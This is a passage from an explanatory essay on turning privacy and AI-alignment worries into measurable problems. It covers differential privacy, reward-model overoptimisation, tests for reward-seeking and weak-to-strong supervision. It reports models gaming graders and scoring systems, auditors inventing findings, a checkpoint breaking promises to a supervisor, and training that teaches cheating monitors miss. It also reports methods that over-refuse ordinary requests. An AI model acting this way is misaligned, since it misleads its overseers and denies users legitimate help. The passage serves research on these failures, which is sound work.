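Composition also changed how researchers could work. One group could prove that a small procedure was private, and another could use it as part of something larger without repeating the proof. Further calculations on the output can't weaken the guarantee either, as long as they don't use the original data again. Simon's architect had to worry that one part of a house would spoil another, but researchers who combine private procedures know that the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the losses from each one.

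### What the definition left out

Dwork did not say how to choose ε. A release with ε = 10 is still differentially private, although one record could make some outcome about 22,000 times as likely. A smaller ε needs more noise, which affects small counts more. An error of ten people hardly matters in a count of 100,000 but makes a count of five useless. Researchers can calculate how each choice of ε affects privacy and accuracy, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy in a village's figures to give up for privacy.

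The definition also permits harm from facts about groups. If a survey links smoking to an expensive disease, insurers may raise premiums for all smokers, including those who refused to take part. Dwork accepted this deliberately because the purpose of statistics is to learn about populations. Protection is also weaker for small groups that share a secret. The limit for c people together is e^(εc), so with ε = ln 3, the ratio for a family of five can reach 243.

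Differential privacy doesn't address some other privacy worries. Dwork notes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually think of privacy as control over who gets information and what they use it for. Differential privacy deals with the risk that remains after an agency has solved those problems, so it doesn't prevent the theft of raw census forms.

### The US census

In 1990, the US Census Bureau began using data swapping to protect the census it holds every ten years. It exchanged the records of households in different areas that matched on chosen variables, but did not disclose how many. According to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021), the Bureau later demonstrated that, without strong safeguards, attackers could identify tens of millions of people from published census data. It switched to differential privacy for the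 2020 census.

Alabama sued in March 2021, and a court refused to block the method. According to a case summary by the American Redistricting Project, the noise would affect the figures for every area smaller than a state. The project also records that a Columbia University professor sued in 2022 to obtain the noisy counts from before the bureau's further processing. He wanted to measure how much this processing, which the privacy guarantee did not require, had distorted the counts.

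A third suit, filed in Florida in September 2025, alleged that differential privacy and a method for filling gaps in the data had deprived the state of two seats in Congress. Judges dismissed it in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). Differential privacy is unlikely to have affected the seat count, which depends on state totals, because the bureau added noise only below that level.

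At the start of 2026, the bureau was still using differential privacy for commuting data, as it had since 2008, and planned to use it for the 2030 census. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of June 4, banned added noise and swapping in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding or grouping figures, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and trustworthy.

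The order does not mention differential privacy, but no useful statistic can satisfy the definition without randomness. For example, an agency that rounds counts to the nearest ten publishes 14 as 10 and 15 as 20. One extra person can therefore raise the probability of publishing 20 from zero to one, which no value of ε allows.

Dwork and many other researchers argued that the ban would make statistics less useful, less protected, or both. They also called it political, quoting a think tank founded by the president's budget director, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status from the census. They replied that the law requires hiding such facts. Johnson and Bowen wrote in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the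 Census Bureau itself had called insufficient. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had been about to start adding noise to its figures. It now groups and rounds them instead, and says that this allows it to publish more data.

In August the Census Bureau indefinitely delayed the main annual figures from its American Community Survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order. The figures came out on October 29 (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The bureau expects to complete the survey's transition by 2029 and to release trial data for the next census in mid-2027. Despite the ban, outside researchers who use the bureau's confidential records can still add noise to their own publications, and so can bureau staff in papers that carry a disclaimer. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with the states that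 supply the data require it.

Friend would have called much of this disagreement an uncertainty about values, which more research does not remove. The definition did make the disagreement easier to state, because critics could dispute a published ε. Swapping also altered the data, but it gave critics no such number to dispute.

### Weakening an impossible demand

Differential privacy does very well on the first four of the five questions. Its objects are defined, though users must decide whether a "record" means one person, one household or one purchase. The test of success is a proof that anyone with the training can check. The definition explicitly assumes that the snoop may know anything and that the agency holding the raw data is trustworthy. Researchers can get feedback easily, because they can check proofs for errors and measure accuracy on invented data without exposing anyone. On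 the fifth question, the definition covers much of the original worry but not all of it. A small ε limits the harm that one's own record can cause, but doesn't prevent harm from facts about groups.

The technique was to prove the naive demand impossible, then replace it with a weaker one that still addresses most of the worry. Statisticians already knew in 1978 that zero risk was impossible, but they still had to judge each case separately. The height example was more useful because it separated the harm Gross would suffer anyway from the harm that depended on her record, and the second kind could be limited.

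The discovery was probably less orderly than this. Dwork wrote that the impossibility result motivated differential privacy, but also that she, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Smith had introduced the noise method in another paper, which had similar results for a closely related definition. Having a working method must have made it easier to see which weaker demand to choose.

Alignment researchers have also tried weakening the demand that an AI agent accept being switched off. They risk choosing a weaker demand because they can meet it. One safeguard is to write down what each weaker version gives up and ask the people who had the original worry whether they still have it. In the privacy case, a tax evader might accept a ratio of 3, while a smoker worried about her premiums would need a law on what insurers may charge for.

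## Reward hacking: from anecdotes to curves and controlled tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers wanted that measure to capture. Researchers had examples of it long before they could measure it. In the most famous one, an AI player in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and discovers it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever.

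Language models also hack rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor, a model that investigates other models for hidden misbehaviour. They tried one reward for how concerning its findings were and another for its investigations of models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor hacked both, by making up alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, provided that some of the models it investigated had no hidden misbehaviour.

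Such stories prove that reward hacking happens, but they don't show how much harm a given amount of training causes or whether a different reward would have caused less.

### Naming the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out to describe problems that were "ready for experimentation today". It concerned accidents, in which a designer has some objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. It named five problems:

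- **Negative side effects:** a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Reward hacking:** the system finds an unintended way to score well.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot afford to check everything the system does.
- **Safe exploration:** the system has to try things out in order to learn, and some of them are dangerous.
- **Distributional change:** the system meets situations unlike those in its training.

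The paper described these problems in terms of methods that machine learning researchers already used, so a researcher could work on one without first taking a view on superintelligence. The names were still in use five years later, when *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and organised its discussion around the same five problems. The 2021 paper also described the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds for testing such problems. The agent in a gridworld receives a reward, while the experimenters keep a separate performance score that the agent never sees.

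Reward hacking had a name but still lacked a definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the original definition of an accident, in which the designer's objective is "perhaps informally specified". If the objective exists only in the designer's head, other people can't measure how far a system has strayed from it. The gridworlds avoided this problem because their designers could write down the true objective, but nobody can write one down for giving a helpful answer to a medical question.

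### Goodhart's law

Economists knew a general version of the problem. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less useful when people make it a target.

It can operate in at least two ways, only one of which makes things worse than before. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Answers with a proxy score of 2 then have an average quality of 1, and those with a score of 4 have an average quality of 2. The score rises more than the quality because high scores are partly luck, but choosing higher-scoring answers still gives better ones on average.

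For quality to fall, the proxy has to get less accurate as the scores rise. This can easily happen with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of ordinary answers and then scores new answers in place of those people. If training pushes a language model towards answers unlike any that people compared, the reward model has little relevant data, and the highest scores may go to answers it mistakenly overrates.

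### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline. Human judges would have been expensive, because the differences were small and each point on a curve needed many judgements, so they used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold standard. They trained a smaller proxy model on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

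The optimisation used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning, the training with rewards described in the first section, changes the model itself.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they needed to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer from the optimised model, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under that model than under the starting one, then average over many answers. The distance d is the square root of this average. With R(d) for the change in the gold score, the curves that fitted were:

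- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the early gain per unit of distance in best-of-n sampling, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method, so they mean somewhat different things in the two formulas.

Take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.1:

| d | Proxy's usefulness, α − βd | True score, R(d) |
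|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The true score peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = 5. By d = 10, the optimisation has undone all the improvement. The proxy score doesn't show this decline, because best-of-n sampling always picks the answer with the highest proxy score.

These values make the arithmetic easy, but they describe an unusually good proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n if there are no ties, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. With β = 0.3, the true score would peak at d ≈ 1.7, which takes 43 answers, and would return to zero at about 180,000 answers.

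For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

The fitted curves made accurate predictions, and α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. This is a large advance on the boat example because a researcher who proposes a better reward model can now predict how much it should delay the peak, and other researchers can test that prediction.

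The gold model makes the experiment possible but also limits what it can show. It is correct by definition, whereas people are sometimes impressed by a confident mistake. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from its judge, but not how far the judge departs from what is good. It is also of limited help in deciding when to stop a real training run, because the developer sees the proxy's score and has to pay people for a better measure.

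### What later work changed

Some developers now train language models on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) tested whether this avoids the problem and found that it does not. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fit them surprisingly well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. Correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

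The effect of data quantity is also less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help a developer decide whether to buy more human judgements or a larger reward model.

Nobody has yet stopped models from hacking their rewards. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own reports describe it in recent leading models. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor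 could not detect, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

### Models that seek reward as such

The boat had no concept of a reward. A present-day language model has read a great deal about how developers train language models, and it could learn to work out what its grader scores highly and do that. The grader is whatever scores its output, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking using a programming task on which a model could cheat. A model that cheats because it expects a higher score is doing both. A model that considers cheating but holds back because a grader would probably detect it is seeking reward without hacking it, and its code looks perfectly good.

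The worry is hard to test because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that shares the developer's aims. Their answers differ when the grader is absent or easy to fool, which is also when the developer is least likely to find out.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is trying to satisfy a grader instead of the user. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But models can take a grader into account without writing that down. They may also recognise an artificial conflict between user and grader as a test. One model chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward that choice.

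In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made reward-seeking measurable by defining it as a causal effect, namely how much changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. Most of the team work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and the rest at OpenAI.

To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and memos, written as though some claim were true. ("Belief" here means that the model tends to answer and act as though the claim were true.) Most of the claims concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a one-line expression). The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model would have no behaviour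 to copy.

In early trials, the team taught a model only what one party wanted. This failed, because a model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too. They therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model:

1. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. The other copy learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

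The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in copy 1 minus the rate in copy 2. If both copies write comprehensions 60% of the time, the gap is zero, because a general tendency to write them cancels out. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The team ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European law as a control that should have little effect on a programming model.

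### Checking the measure, then using it

Nobody knows what an ordinary model is pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues first built models with known aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each model was trained to please every time. For example, when the grader was set against users, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

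On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The team blamed the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, and training did move the model towards users. But the validation is less convincing if a wrong result can be explained away, so a better-trained version would be worth testing.

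Another check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the difference between the two models matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

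The team then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style questions, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. If the late checkpoints had merely absorbed documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

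In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted tasks finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
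|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break a promise and multiplied the odds for the late one by nearly 70. A similar difference between the checkpoints appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

Both early figures are well below the rate before the model saw any documents, probably because documents about honesty made it more honest regardless of which side they said the grader was on. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than looking at any single percentage.

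The findings come from only one training run, before safety training, and almost entirely from programming. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often there. Højmark and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that "reward-seeker" is too narrow a category, since several similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks.

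An early replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. It did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little training, or the wrong kind, to become reward-seeking, or the o3 result may be less general than it looks.

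### Why a trait spreads during training

To choose between those explanations, researchers need to know what makes reward-seeking more common. One widespread argument is that working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly every task, while a trick for one task helps only on that task. *Physics of RL* (2026) built a toy mathematical model of this argument. In the model, reward-seeking came to dominate if the training tasks were varied enough, even when it started out very rare.

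Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, replaces the verbal argument with a framework for measurement. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address them. The team tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

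A separate group at Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the answer's reproductive success, w̄ is the average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait do better.

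Suppose 20% of a model's attempts mention the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. Average success is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the covariance between mentioning the grader and succeeding is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.032. If training made each attempt more common in proportion to its success, mentions of the grader would rise by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 points, to 27%. They would spread because they are correlated with success, even though training doesn't reward them directly. Real training changes probabilities in a more complicated way, but when Soubki and colleagues applied their version of this calculation to language models, its estimates closely tracked the observed changes.

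To test whether the toy model's result about variety helps explain the Olmo result, researchers could train copies of an open model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of task types, and measure the grader gap in each. If variety contributes, the gap should grow with the number of task types.

### Both worries against the five questions

| | Over-optimising a proxy | Seeking reward |
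|---|---|---|
| Defined objects | Yes: the gold score and the distance d | Yes: the gap between two retrained copies, though not the motive behind it |
| Success test | Whether the curve predicts new runs, and whether a remedy moves the peak | Whether the measure finds a planted aim, and whether a remedy shrinks the gap |
| Stated assumptions | The gold model is always right | The documents change beliefs about preferences and little else |
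| Affordable feedback | Yes, since no human judges are needed | Safe but laborious, and outsiders can't get the o3 checkpoints |
| Link to the worry | Good for errors of the proxy, poor for errors of the people it imitates | Good for programming tasks, uncertain elsewhere |

Developers could weaken the test for reward-seeking by training against it. If they trained models until the grader gap disappeared, the models might learn only to ignore invented documents. The gap would then no longer be a reliable measure of reward-seeking, an example of Goodhart's law. It is safer to use the test only for checking models.

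Both lines of work depend on building a setting in which the experimenter knows a truth that would be hidden in practice. Gao and colleagues knew the true score because they had chosen the model that defined it. Højmark and colleagues knew which party their test models were trying to please because they had trained the models to please that party. The impossible programming tasks in the first section work the same way, since every report of success on them is false.

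Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) published a model on which others can test methods of investigation. It was trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had earlier tried to discover the hidden objective of the original version of this model, and the organisers could check their answers because they had planted it. Such a model is useful for comparing methods, but success with it doesn't guarantee success with an aim that nobody planted. A planted aim may be easier to find because somebody could describe it in advance.

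## Weak-to-strong supervision: a problem with a score that machines can pursue

Another worry about alignment is that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and to approve or reject work they only partly understand, such as a program with a million lines of complicated code.

The worry is hard to study because anyone who could tell whether the supervision had worked could have supervised the system directly. Researchers have worked around this by giving the system a weaker supervisor and having a better judge, who takes no part in the supervision, check whether it worked.

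### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, started from the language model GPT-3, which was trained on so much medical writing that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that it was the best it could give.

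Her proposal, known as sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get work from the model that is as good as the experts' own. For example, people who can't program might try to train a model to code as well as software engineers do. The experts only judge the result, providing the ground truth that will be missing when no human expert is better than the model.

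A commenter on Cotra's post objected that people have faced this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. The commenter expected them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer would. This is a reason to think that the problem is hard and that sandwiching models a real situation.

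Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They gave people multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The others came from QuALITY and were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

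| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. They also learned to ask about each possible answer in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier responses could not influence its later ones.

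The participants were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. Bowman and colleagues combined four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A supervisor with that error rate on their most confident answers is not ready to approve a million lines of code.

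The experiment was also easier than Cotra's version. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but real supervisors of a superhuman system would not. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants because they did better without the model than the model did alone, so they were not weaker than the model.

A sandwiching experiment also stops working once the model catches up with the experts. Cotra's answer was that methods which had worked for people at several levels of ability would probably keep working a little beyond the level of the best human, though nobody can check that in advance.

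### Replacing the person with a weak model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed people from the experiment altogether. They worked at OpenAI, on a team set up to study the control of superhuman systems, and used a small language model as the supervisor of a large one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the small model on a task using the correct answers, and measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
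2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for everything the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

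If the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, then PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

Experimenters need a wide gap in accuracy between the two models, because PGR divides by that gap. In this example, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 64% instead of 80%, the same error would change it by 0.25. A high PGR also doesn't mean the student is reliable. A PGR of 0.97 would put the student in the example at 79.4% accuracy, still wrong about one time in five.

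Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can outperform its small teacher because it already represents the task well from its earlier training, and the labels only need to show it which task is wanted. Suppose the small model labels film reviews as favourable or hostile and makes scattered mistakes. The large model finds no pattern in the mistakes, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one. If the small model instead marks every long review as favourable, the large model can learn to do the same. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate.

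The results varied a lot by task. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap across 22 sets of language questions when its supervisor was a much smaller model at the level of GPT-2. The PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually about 0.1 on predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. The low score on predicting preferences matters most because that task is the closest to how developers actually train models to behave.

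Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this simple change raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

Other researchers could now work on the problem without OpenAI's models or any human participants. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same three steps and score. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) took a theoretical approach and derived a formula in which the student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals the misfit between them, meaning how far they disagree. If the formula holds outside the theory's assumptions, it would be useful, because researchers can measure the misfit without knowing which model is right.

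### Is a weak model like a human supervisor?

The experiment is relevant to the original worry only if supervising a large model with a small one is like people supervising a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues named two ways the situations may differ, both of which would make the experiment easier than the real problem.

One difference concerns imitation. Large models learn from so much human writing that a superhuman model will be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. It could learn to give the answer its supervisor would approve of instead of its own best answer. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less.

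The other concerns where the knowledge comes from. GPT-4's training data probably included many questions like the ones in the tests, with good human answers, but no one will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman system can solve. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models. The student had learned from pictures without category labels, and it still did much better than its weak supervisor. That is encouraging, but people recognise objects easily, so the test did not cover superhuman problems.

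Human errors may also be systematic. As the film review example shows, a student is more likely to learn consistent mistakes than scattered ones. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks on which humans make consistent mistakes.

The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because the small model only provides labels, whereas Bowman's participants asked follow-up questions, looked for contradictions and demanded quotations. A human supervisor could combine these methods with whatever researchers learn about training on imperfect labels.

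Neither sandwiching nor weak-to-strong training tests what happens if the stronger party is trying to deceive the weaker one. Cotra conceded this about her own proposal, but argued that small cases of deception would probably come before large ones, and that researchers used to working with capable models would be better placed to notice them.

Experiments could test some of these doubts. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model, then checking whether the results resemble those from a weak model's supervision. Children would suit this test because they make human mistakes on questions whose answers adults know.

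### Nine agents and one score

A program can compute PGR without human judgment, which isn't true of most measures in alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic used this property to test whether its own models could do weak-to-strong research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The training examples came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and some of the test examples came from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, were held back for later.

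Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could run experiments, post findings to a shared forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' lead is real, but they had more favourable conditions. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit as often as they liked. With unlimited submissions, an agent can keep whichever methods happen to suit the test examples, so some of the 0.97 may be luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the agents' search.

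The agents needed some direction, but not much. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed sequence of steps also hindered them because they couldn't try a small experiment before a large one.

The methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The programming score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were poor for code.

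Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method had earlier scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed. The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly by checking whether the student's first guess agrees, then corrects the doubtful labels and trains the student again. Sonnet's first guesses were too weak a signal to correct much. The trial shows that a method that works well on small models can fail on a large one, but it didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

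The agents also exploited the scoring. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, and others used the scoring system to improve their results without improving their method. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them, and blocking one trick led to others. A few tricks did not use the weak supervisor, so they would have raised the PGR without showing how a weak supervisor can guide a strong student.

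### Ten failures with benchmarks

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases. The ten included deception, making up facts, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal to do harm. An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

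For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to retrain a small open model. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but another benchmark was hidden from them, and a monitor read their code before it ran. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero.

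The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the team selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. A more informative result is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

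The study's most useful finding for test designers is that methods developed on a single benchmark generally did little to improve results on others. When a team of agents could see only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% and −12% on two others. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved on their own benchmark but, on average, hardly at all on the rest. Some methods scored well by teaching the model to refuse nearly everything, and only a separate check on harmless requests revealed this.

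Even using several benchmarks has limits. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the rankings and tested them in Petri, where 10 is the worst score. On deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The winner showed no visible gain in safety over the middle method. This resembles the flattening that Gao and colleagues found as optimisation went on, although eight methods are too few to establish the shape of the relationship.

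The agents' methods may also have made the model worse at following instructions. The methods had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities, but the check could detect only large losses. Scores on following instructions fell in all ten cases. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a drop in all ten.

### The bottleneck moves to evaluation

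Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can pursue without overfitting. Chen and colleagues divide the work similarly, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining the best ones. An agent cost them about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

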